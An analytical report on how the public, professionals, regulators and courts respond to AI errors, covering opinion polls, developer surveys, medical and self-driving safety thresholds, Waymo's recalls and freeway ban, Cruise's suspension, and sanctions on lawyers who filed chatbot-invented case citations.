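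Pew surveyed Americans about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and less than eight months later concern about AI had risen by 14 percentage points. Over the next three years it hardly moved, although AI kept spreading. If using AI made people wary of it, concern should have kept rising. The jump fits better with people hearing about AI than using it, and even in 2026, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots (The Next Web, 2026). Acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, so the shift wasn't only American.

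Since 2023, concern has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and risen by 13 among adults under 30, leaving the average flat. Young adults are the best evidence for Tangermann's claim, because most of them use chatbots. But they also have complaints other than unreliable answers. McClain and Park note that young adults are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

Opinion also differs greatly between countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index report, describes very high optimism about AI in Indonesia and China and some of the lowest in Japan. Between 2024 and 2025, Indonesia had several of the largest increases in agreement with statements about AI, while trust fell notably in some other countries, so there is no single worldwide trend in distrust to explain.

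People tend to use AI more in countries where they trust it more. Workers in India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust and deliberate use at work, while workers in Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia rank low on both. Trust may lead people to use AI, or use may build trust, but neither explanation fits the idea that exposure causes distrust.

### Are people worried about mistakes or about jobs?

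Pew's main question puts people who worry that AI makes things up in the same category as people who worry that it works well enough to take their jobs. A more accurate system would reassure the first group and alarm the second.

Answers to Pew's separate question about jobs suggest that fear of replacement explains some of the recent change. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The table, calculated from McClain and Park's figures, shows the percentage-point change in each age group over those two years.

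| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |

The age groups fall in the same order on both measures. Four groups are weak evidence, and something else, such as a bad job market for graduates, could have made young people more pessimistic in general. But jobs explain the pattern more easily than errors do, since there is no obvious reason why chatbots would have started giving worse answers to 25-year-olds than to 60-year-olds.

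People can find AI useful and still fear what it will do to them. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the polling company's surveys, reports that 62% of workers across 32 countries say AI saved them time at work in the past year, but that two-thirds of workers expect it to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a survey of 37 countries.

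Medicine shows why it helps to ask about each worry separately. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being part of tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. People were split on whether AI would make patients' health better or worse, but they were more pessimistic about its other effects. About half thought AI would damage the relationship between patients and doctors, and about half thought it would make health information less secure. A hospital that halved its program's error rate would not address either of those objections.

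Distrust of AI extends to technology executives, according to surveys in Europe and America reported in Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). This could affect how people respond to errors, because a user who thinks a company is careless may blame carelessness for a wrong answer that a user who likes the company might put down to bad luck. None of these polls tests whether this happens.

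People who avoid AI don't always distrust it. The Next Web reports that 60% of Americans who don't use chatbots cite a lack of interest as the reason.

These distinctions help explain why concern about AI rose in polls during years when experiments found less reluctance to rely on it. Experimenters usually ask about one system doing one task, whereas Pew asks people how they feel about AI spreading through daily life.

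### Do developers trust AI's accuracy less?

Software developers are a better group for studying distrust of AI's accuracy, because they adopted AI early, use it heavily, and can often check whether its code works by running it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed them about AI every year since 2023.

The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2025 trust figure comes from ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

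| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable towards AI tools | Trust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% |
| 2026 | no comparable figure | 62% | different question |

Developers' use of AI grew by 18 points between 2023 and 2024 while their trust in its accuracy held steady. In 2025, that trust fell by 10 points, and the share who actively distrusted AI's accuracy rose from about 30% to 46%. Fear of losing their jobs doesn't seem to explain the change. According to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 64% of developers did not see AI as a threat to their job in 2025, down only slightly from 68% a year earlier.

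The 2025 fall may be much smaller than it looks, however, because the people answering may have changed. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question about accuracy. About 37,600 had said they used AI tools, so Stack Overflow seems to have put the question only to users. If it put the question to everyone in 2025, the 21% who didn't use AI would have pulled the average down. In the extreme case, where every one of them distrusted AI, the figures for users alone would be:

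trust among users = 33 ÷ 79 ≈ 42%

distrust among users = (46 − 21) ÷ 79 ≈ 32%

Those figures are almost the same as in 2024. Real non-users wouldn't all give the same answer, so this is an upper limit on what the change could explain. The change would also help explain why unfavourable views of AI tools rose from 6.4% to 20.4% in a year. The number of answers to that question in 2024 suggests that Stack Overflow had left out developers with no plans to use AI.

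Stack Overflow's own explanation is less convincing. It says in its retrospective that a neutral option introduced in 2025 shifted some of the answers, but the 2024 question about accuracy already had a neutral option, which 27% chose. Its blog also reports that trust fell from 40% to 29% in 2025, but both figures seem to leave out people who trusted AI "highly".

The 2026 survey went the other way. Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. Hardly any of that increase can be taken at face value, because the survey replaced a scale from high trust to high distrust with a list of situations:

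- 48% trusted AI when they could easily verify the output.
- 16% trusted it for low-risk work only.
- 16% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important decisions.
- 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.
- 12% did not trust it for most work.

A developer who trusts code only after checking it counts towards the 87%, but she could have held the same view a year earlier and answered "somewhat distrust". The new question is still a better guide to error tolerance. Nearly half of developers seem willing to accept mistakes they can catch. Insisting on a check makes sense for anyone responsible for the result, such as a lawyer who could face court sanctions for a false citation.

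Developers who use AI more also like it more. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users view AI positively, compared with 62% of all respondents. But enthusiasts are more likely to become daily users, and *Fostering Developers' Trust in AI*, a paper from Google, reports that developers who trust generative AI use it more. As Our World in Data points out, Stack Overflow's respondents also choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of developers. If people with strong feelings about AI became more likely to respond, the averages could change even if developers' opinions in general did not.

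### How a better tool can disappoint more

Stack Overflow suggested in 2024 that developers' enthusiasm had slipped because AI's results were disappointing. The idea has a long history in research on customer satisfaction, where it goes by the name of expectation-disconfirmation theory. People judge a product partly by the gap between what they expected and what they got. Applied to errors, the simplest version is:

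disappointment = errors seen − errors expected

Distrust of AI could grow even as the technology improves, if promises grow faster than performance. Suppose an AI tool gets 20 out of every 100 coding tasks wrong, and its advertising led a developer to expect 15 failures. A year later, a new version gets only 10 wrong, but the advertising now leads her to expect 1. The tool disappoints her more even though it makes half as many mistakes, because the gap between the failures she expected and the failures she saw has grown from 5 to 9.

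A disappointed user won't necessarily stop using the tool. For the lawyer looking up court rulings, an error on first use raised her estimate of the chance that the tool was faulty from 5% to 61%. If advertising had convinced her that the chance was only 0.1%, the same error would have raised it to about 3%. She would have been more surprised by the error but less likely to think the tool was faulty. High expectations can make people unhappier about a mistake and more willing to keep using the tool afterward, which is one way use and dissatisfaction could rise together.

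Experiments show that modest expectations can make people happier with an imperfect system. For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett studied an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. They tried three ways of preparing people for its mistakes: stating its accuracy, giving examples of how it worked, and letting users adjust how readily it flagged a message. These methods made people significantly more willing to accept the assistant, though it still made just as many mistakes.

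They also compared two versions of the assistant, one that raised more false alarms and one that missed more meetings. Although both were equally accurate, people preferred the one with more false alarms, perhaps because dismissing a wrong suggestion takes a moment, while finding a missed meeting means rereading the email.

A year later, Khadpe and colleagues tested descriptions of a chatbot in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. The chatbot's replies secretly came from people, who didn't know which description each participant had been given. After using the chatbot, participants rated it more highly if it had been compared to something less competent, such as a toddler, than if it had been compared to something more competent, such as an executive. But comparisons that suggested competence made people keener to try it.

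That result presents companies with a tradeoff, because big promises attract users but then disappoint them, while modest promises please the users who come but may attract fewer. A company that promises little could lose customers to rivals that promise more before those customers discover how good its product is. However, the experiment doesn't show how people react to serious errors. Human operators gave the chatbot human-level performance, so the experiment mostly measured pleasant surprise.

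The developer surveys are consistent with this account. In 2023, 77% of respondents expected writing code with AI to look somewhat or very different within a year. In 2024, 45% of professional developers rated AI tools as bad or very poor at complex tasks. The most common complaint in 2025 was about answers that were almost right. Stack Overflow's blog puts the share who complained of this at 45%, and ADMIN Magazine's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2025) puts it at 66%. Code that is nearly right raises hopes and then takes time to fix, so it may disappoint more than code that obviously fails. But the surveys don't test the theory, because Stack Overflow didn't ask the same developers what they had expected and what they got.

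### Does understanding AI make people trust it less?

People might also lose enthusiasm for AI because they learn how it works. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared people's knowledge of AI with their willingness to use it. In data from several countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it.

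People who knew less about AI were keener on it, and differences in how capable or ethical they thought it was didn't account for this. They were more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link between knowing less and being keener was weaker for tasks that don't seem to require those qualities. If this explanation is right, teaching people about AI could make them less keen on it even if they came away thinking it worked well.

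An older study, *Adopting AI: How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, found nearly the opposite. Horowitz, Kahn and two colleagues surveyed American adults in 2018 and 2020 about self-driving vehicles, automated surgery, autonomous weapons and cyber defence. People who were familiar with AI and similar technology were more supportive of every use except weapons, and people who used ride-hailing apps were more positive about self-driving vehicles.

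The contempt came from a different kind of familiarity. People were less supportive when the technology would affect their own lives directly, especially if it would take over a task they usually did themselves. Someone who has driven for 30 years knows how many odd situations come up on the road, and may also enjoy driving.

The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Tully and her co-authors asked mainly about people's willingness to use AI, while the older surveys asked whether people supported particular applications, most of which they would never operate. The older surveys also predate ChatGPT. In 2018, people familiar with AI often had a technical job or an interest in technology, and they may have been optimistic about machines before they learned anything about AI.

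In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) looked separately at how trust relates to using AI and to understanding it. They surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of whom studied computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less. Students who said they understood how language models work rated their trust at 3.06, compared with 3.35 for the rest. Both differences remained when they analysed use and understanding together.

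The difference for use is more convincing than the one for understanding, which only just reached statistical significance. Students also rated their own understanding, and those ratings may have little to do with what they knew. The survey also doesn't show whether using ChatGPT builds trust or trust leads to more use.

Interviews with four of the students suggest that experience can raise or lower trust. One came to trust ChatGPT more after checking its answers and finding them "accurate or close enough", though he still wouldn't rely on it for anything important. Another had begun to trust it for gathering information, until he looked up the references it gave him and found they didn't exist. Each student's trust changed according to whether he found errors, so an average across users would hide most of the change.

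AI's loss of magic is a poor explanation for the national trends. In Switzerland, acceptance fell mainly among people without university degrees, who probably knew less about AI on average. They may have had more wonder to lose, but nobody measured this. AI experts, who should find the technology least magical, are also far more optimistic than the public. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of American experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. Experts chose to work on AI, so these figures don't prove that knowledge makes people optimistic, but they do show that people can know a lot about AI and still have high hopes for it.

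### Is AI going through a hype cycle?

Many people describe falling enthusiasm for AI as a stage in the hype cycle, a curve popularised by the research firm Gartner. Excitement about a new technology rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovers gradually as people learn what the technology is good for. If tolerance for errors followed the same curve, people would be angry about mistakes during the trough and more patient later.

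Pew's data don't follow the curve. The share of Americans who were more excited than concerned was 18% in 2021, fell to 10% by the summer of 2023, and has stayed at about that level. The data show no clear peak in public excitement before the fall and no recovery after it. Excitement may have peaked between surveys. It may also have peaked among investors and executives while the public stayed wary, in which case the cycle doesn't describe public opinion.

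The developer surveys look more like a hype cycle, with favourability falling from 77% to 60% and then rising to 62%. But a two-point rise is weak evidence of recovery, especially after a change in the wording of the answers, and much of the earlier fall could be due to a change in who responded. Even a large recovery could reflect improvements in AI coding tools, which were substantial between 2025 and 2026.

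The curve is also hard to prove wrong. It doesn't specify how far enthusiasm should fall or for how long, so its defenders can call any disappointment the trough, however long it lasts. To test the curve, researchers would have to define a peak, a trough and a recovery in advance, then follow many technologies, including those that fail.

The Economist estimated in a 2024 article, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the hype cycle from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Many others spread without a slump, and some slump and never recover. The cycle seems more common than it is because people remember technologies like the internet, which slumped and recovered, and forget the ones that never did. A company that releases an unreliable product now, expecting the public to become more forgiving once the hype has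 passed, is therefore taking a bigger risk than the cycle suggests.

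## How much safer than a human driver or doctor must a machine be?

People usually say they would accept a lower error rate from a machine than from a person doing the same job. Staff at a Danish hospital wanted AI to make about 40% fewer mistakes than people. Survey respondents in China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Regulators don't use such a number. California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026, even though they are, by the company's own figures, more than five times as safe as human drivers.

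### What hospital staff and patients accept

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes the day a Copenhagen hospital began using a program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis (a wearing down of the joint) from X-rays. A local expert thought the program had misdiagnosed the first patient. The team had spent almost a year preparing, and they were surprised by how sceptical the mistake made them.

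The program had been wrong 13% of the time in an earlier test, so an error on the first patient shouldn't have told the team much. But it left them wondering how many errors would be too many. At a morning meeting in February 2022, they asked the radiology department's staff, from radiologists to secretaries, what error rate would be acceptable for human readers reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and what rate would be acceptable for AI. The table compares the average answers with error rates from earlier research.

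| Reader | Error rate the staff would accept | Error rate in earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3% | 10–14% |
| AI | 6.8% | 13% |

The staff accepted roughly the error rate that human readers already have. They may have treated it as normal because they had worked with it for years. The program was about as accurate as the human readers, but it did not meet the stricter standard the staff set for AI.

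The survey was small and informal, and the evidence for the gap depends partly on leaving one person out. Of the 45 people who answered both questions, Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one who would accept errors 30% of the time from humans and 80% of the time from AI. That person probably misread the question, but the published figures imply that with the answer included, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 8% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answers about AI.

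Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that people forgive coworkers partly because they like them, and that they don't feel this goodwill toward a program. They also point out that regulators usually approve medical AI in a "locked" form, which doesn't change with use. Unlike a trainee, who can learn from misreading an X-ray, a locked program will make the same mistake each time it reads that image.

Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, found a similar double standard among patients. They interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where a program was already helping to read breast scans in a trial. The women thought missing a cancer was devastating, but accepted it much more readily from a radiologist than from an AI. Their main reason was that humans naturally make mistakes, whereas most of them expected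 technology used in healthcare to make none. A few disagreed, saying that neither people nor AI can always be right. The interviewers had asked directly whether it would matter who missed the cancer, which may have encouraged the women to find a difference.

Human fallibility is a reason to blame a radiologist less for missing a cancer, but the woman is just as ill whether a person or a program missed it. A demand for perfection would also have ruled out a program tested in a trial of 55,581 women. Using it in place of one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan led to more detected cancers and fewer women called back for further tests.

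Two of the women gave a better reason: a machine's errors can be systematic. They said a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, but a program that makes the same mistake everywhere could be catastrophic.

They have a point, even if the program and the radiologist have the same error rate. Suppose each misses 20% of cancers. If a different radiologist reads a woman's next scan, and the two readers' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of cancers. But if the program always misses a particular kind of tumour, it will miss the same 20% again, leaving five times as many cancers undetected after two scans. The real difference would be smaller, because tumours grow and become easier to see, and because radiologists with similar training probably share some blind spots.

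The same argument favours using a program alongside a radiologist. If they tend to miss different cancers, together they may catch more than two radiologists who miss the same ones. All 16 women were willing to accept AI as long as a radiologist also read the scans. Systematic errors are therefore a good reason not to let a program work alone, but a weaker reason to demand a lower error rate when someone else is checking its work. Such errors can also be easier to correct, because a developer who finds a fix that works can send it to every hospital at once.

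### Why people want self-driving cars to be several times safer

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others human-driven ones, at different levels of risk given as deaths per kilometre driven or deaths relative to population size. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), they rated each risk as one they would never accept, find hard to accept, find easy to accept or fully accept.

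Liu and colleagues then modelled how the share of people who accepted a risk changed with the logarithm of that risk. Comparing the results for the two kinds of car shows how many times as safe self-driving cars must be to gain the same acceptance. For example, if half of people accept human-driven cars at 8 deaths per billion kilometres, but half accept self-driving cars only at 2, then self-driving cars have to be four times as safe. The study found that they had to be four to five times as safe. On a logarithmic curve, each halving of the risk increases the number of people who accept it by the same amount. Going from 2 deaths to 1 would therefore gain as much acceptance as going from 8 to 4, but save only a quarter as many lives.

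In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their result "not conclusive" because it came from a single survey. But *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, later found the same range of four to five in China and South Korea.

In the first study of *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans to imagine that Uber and Lyft had begun either offering self-driving cars or publishing the safety records of their human drivers. Participants used a slider to show how much safer than the average driver the car or the human driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. A setting of 10% meant 10% fewer accidents than average drivers have, and 100% meant no accidents. Only 11% of people would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the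 average driver.

One reason is that people think they drive very well. The participants' median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Those who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from a self-driving car. If they were as safe as they thought, their demand would be reasonable, because a car only slightly safer than the average driver would put them in more danger.

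Some people who rate themselves safer than the average driver may be right, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average number of crashes. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers have one crash each in their lives, and the other ten have 11 each. The average is two crashes, so 90% of drivers have half the average number. However, in their second study, Shariff and colleagues asked people what percentage of other drivers they were safer than. Most people can't be in the top half on that measure, but participants still rated themselves too highly. In a third study, the researchers tried to correct this bias and found it hard to overcome.

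The other reason is algorithm aversion. When the safety level was high, people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver. The second study suggests that this depended on how safe they thought their own driving was. The published results imply that, for a car or driver safer than 75% of motorists, people who didn't think they were that safe themselves had about three times the odds of accepting the human driver as of accepting the machine. Among people who thought they were safer than that, the odds were nearly equal. These more confident drivers seem to have been reluctant to ride with either.

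Liu, Wang and Vincent offer a third explanation. When they described a self-driving car and a human-driven one as equally safe, people accepted less risk from the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because it aroused stronger negative feelings. People may not have believed the safety figures. Someone who suspects a company of exaggerating might hear "five times as safe" and assume the true figure is closer to twice. The safety multiple people demand would then partly reflect doubt about the evidence, and it could shrink as the evidence improved.

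### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

Demands and safety records are easier to compare on a single scale. If a car avoids a given share of crashes, then:

times as safe = 1 ÷ (1 − share of crashes avoided)

| Crashes avoided | Times as safe | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | A level at which 11% of Americans would ride |
| 66% | 2.9 | How the median American rated their own driving |
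| 75–80% | 4–5 | The demand in China and South Korea |
| 82% | 5.6 | Waymo's record on crashes with injuries |
| 95% | 20 | Waymo's record on serious crashes |

Waymo itself calculated the 82% figure by comparing its cars with human drivers in similar conditions, using data from more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The 95% figure, which Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also comes from Waymo.

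Waymo seems to meet the demand for cars four to five times as safe as human drivers. But the people in Tianjin were judging the risk of death, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show how it compares on deaths. The American average is a little over one death per 100 million miles. Over 270 million miles, average drivers would be involved in about three deaths and cars five times as safe in fewer than one, a difference so small that chance could easily create or hide it.

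California acted on a much narrower problem. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, describes how it began. Six times in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

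Waymo restricted freeway driving and decided on a recall. By June 29 it had installed new software in every affected car and had already begun to resume freeway service. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), a later filing lists eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9.

Two incidents in early November led to the ban. Three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo began to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Drivers widely shared a video of the encounter.

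The California Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the freeway ban on November 11. Its spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers were present. He stressed that these came after earlier restrictions and corrections in response to the May incidents. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company also chose to suspend freeway rides in other states, but its cars kept driving on city streets.

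California's DMV gave no figure in its reasons for how much safer than a human driver a self-driving car must be. Under the state's rules, the department can revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an "unreasonable risk" of injury or an "imminent hazard". Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the rules don't define an unreasonable risk, so a company can't know in advance what crash rate would be low enough, or whether any rate would be.

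An average safety record can be misleading. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so its overall record could hide a weakness on freeways. The average also combines risks to different people. A rider benefits from a safer journey, but a construction worker outside the car may face a new danger and gain nothing.

Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, but 11 incidents are too few to prove that such incidents are harmless. If one in ten ended in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incidents.

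If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban will also lead to more crashes among people who switch to human-driven cars for those journeys. In its published reasons, the DMV doesn't weigh those crashes against the danger to construction workers.

### Do regulators respond to averages, odd failures or candour?

Waymo's cars have made mistakes that few human drivers would, such as trying to overtake a row of police cars holding back traffic, but regulators have also acted on mistakes that people often make. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a single unoccupied car that reached a flooded section of road on April 20, detected the water and slowed down, but didn't stop. Although human drivers misjudge floodwater too, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and put the share with the defect at 100%.

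Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it can carry out a recall of this kind by changing the software or limiting where and when the cars drive, without sending them back to a factory. The 100% figure reflects the problem that the two Swedish women described. We learn little about other drivers when one person drives into a flood, but every Waymo with the same software may do the same thing. One incident can therefore be enough for a recall, however low the average crash rate is.

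The table lists five Waymo recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers the first, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the last two.

| Recall | Fault | Incidents behind it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | Several, with no collisions | New software by November 17, 2025 |
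| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | One | Limits on driving where flooding is likely |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | At least 13 | New software by June 29 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 11, with no collisions | No freeway rides, and no final fix yet |
| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to police directing traffic | At least one collision | New software by November 6 |

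In the school-bus and construction-zone cases, regulators took further action because the same failure happened again after a fix. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report that a Waymo had passed a stopped bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo then updated its software. In November 2026 the agency began a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. California's freeway ban also followed a failure that recurred after a fix.

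A failure that recurs after an attempted fix is more worrying than the first. A car that drives into a construction zone has a fault, but if cars keep doing it after a recall, the company may also be unable to tell when it has fixed a fault. That makes its assurances about other faults less convincing. The hospital and the lawyer in the earlier examples would have similar reasons to worry if a tool repeated an error its developer claimed to have corrected.

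The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows why candour matters. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while pulling over. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver.

The DMV's main reasons for the suspension were that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said it learned from another government agency that the car had moved again after stopping, which Cruise had not initially disclosed. Cruise said at the time that it had shown officials the full video, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. According to the California State Assembly,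 Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA reports that Waymo reported the crash to the agency the same day and described the child's injuries as minor. Two federal agencies opened investigations, but Waymo kept its driverless taxis on the road.

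Openness probably contributed to the difference, but we can't tell from these cases how much. The woman in San Francisco was seriously hurt, and the Cruise car worsened her injuries with a manoeuvre that few human drivers would have made if they knew someone was underneath. The DMV might have suspended Cruise even if the company had disclosed everything immediately. Openness doesn't guarantee leniency either, since Waymo lost its freeway service despite its detailed recall reports.

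Still, a regulator has good reason to impose broader penalties for concealment than for a driving error. If Waymo's cars can't handle construction zones, the DMV can keep them off freeways and let them drive elsewhere. But a regulator relies on a company's own data to judge all of its driving. If the company hides part of one crash, the regulator has reason to doubt its statistics on every other road, and a low reported crash rate becomes much weaker evidence that its cars are safe.

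These cases are too few to establish a general rule, and public attention may also have mattered. A media report prompted the first school-bus investigation, and the video from Interstate 280 spread before the DMV announced its ban. Publicity may have pressured regulators to act, or it may only have alerted them to failures they would have acted on anyway.

### Do people who live with driverless cars demand less of them?

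There is little direct evidence on whether people in cities with driverless taxis demand less safety than people elsewhere. Liu's and Shariff's surveys were done before such taxis were common, so most respondents judged cars they had never ridden in.

If people want a large safety margin because they don't trust the safety figures, years of uneventful rides and public crash data should lower their demands. But riding in a Waymo may not change their minds if they want the margin because they think they are excellent drivers. A fair test would be to ask residents Shariff's question before a driverless service arrives and again a few years later, and to do the same in a similar city without one.

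Pedestrians and cyclists may already be more tolerant than drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which they viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did. Cyclists are exposed to other people's driving every day and, while riding, have no driving of their own to compare with the machine's. But this finding concerns how people travel, not how long they have lived with driverless cars, and pedestrians in a city full of robotaxis may think differently.

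Many riders seem to tolerate Waymo's errors, or at least don't consider them a reason to stop riding. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets after it stopped using freeways. But ridership figures leave out people who quit and include people who never heard about the incidents.

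Residents who don't ride in driverless cars can't opt out of sharing the road with them. They can complain to the city or the state, and they have more to complain about as the fleet grows. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a month will make it about once every ten months. If the company halves the error rate but the fleet drives 20 times as far, the mistake will happen about once a month. The cars are twice as safe in that respect, but residents see ten times as many incidents. A regulator that responds to the number of incidents will seem to grow stricter as the technology spreads, even if the number it tolerates hasn't changed.

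## Have courts and clients become stricter about AI errors?

Since at least 2023, lawyers have been filing documents that cite court cases a chatbot invented. These filings are a better test than driverless cars of whether institutions become stricter over time, because the mistake has stayed much the same while the technology has become familiar. Judges no longer accept ignorance of the problem as an excuse, and some now suspend lawyers or remove them from cases. But the typical fine hasn't clearly risen, and many of the harshest penalties went to lawyers who hid the mistake or repeated it.

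### An "unprecedented circumstance"

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for cases to support a response. In March 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the response without reading any of the cases it cited, and at least six of them didn't exist. One invented opinion began with a claim over a man's death, then became a complaint by a different man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

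In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court filing cited fake cases that ChatGPT had made up. Schwartz, the lawyer who had used it, testified that he took it for a kind of "super search engine" and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." Judge Castel called the filing of fake cases an "unprecedented circumstance", but he applied an old rule that a lawyer who signs a filing must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

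The lawyers then made things much worse. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases, and Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got extra time by falsely saying he was on vacation, then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. The lawyers didn't admit the truth until late May. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had done so in March or April.

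Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and fined them and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The rule allows only as much punishment as deterrence requires, and Castel took account of the lawyers' remorse, their clean records and the heavy publicity. The $5,000 penalized weeks of concealment as well as the fake citations, which matters when comparing it with later fines.

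Many people expected the publicity to solve the problem. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2023 that the story would hopefully "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

### How ignorance stopped being an excuse

Two years after Mata's case, Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama faced a smaller version of the same mistake in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). Lawyers for a former head of the state's prisons had filed two motions containing five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm Butler Snow, had got the citations from ChatGPT, and neither he nor two colleagues whose names were on the motions had checked them. The lawyers admitted the mistake within three days of the judge's order to explain it.

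Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the authorities that license lawyers. She also made them send her order to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the judge in each of their pending cases.

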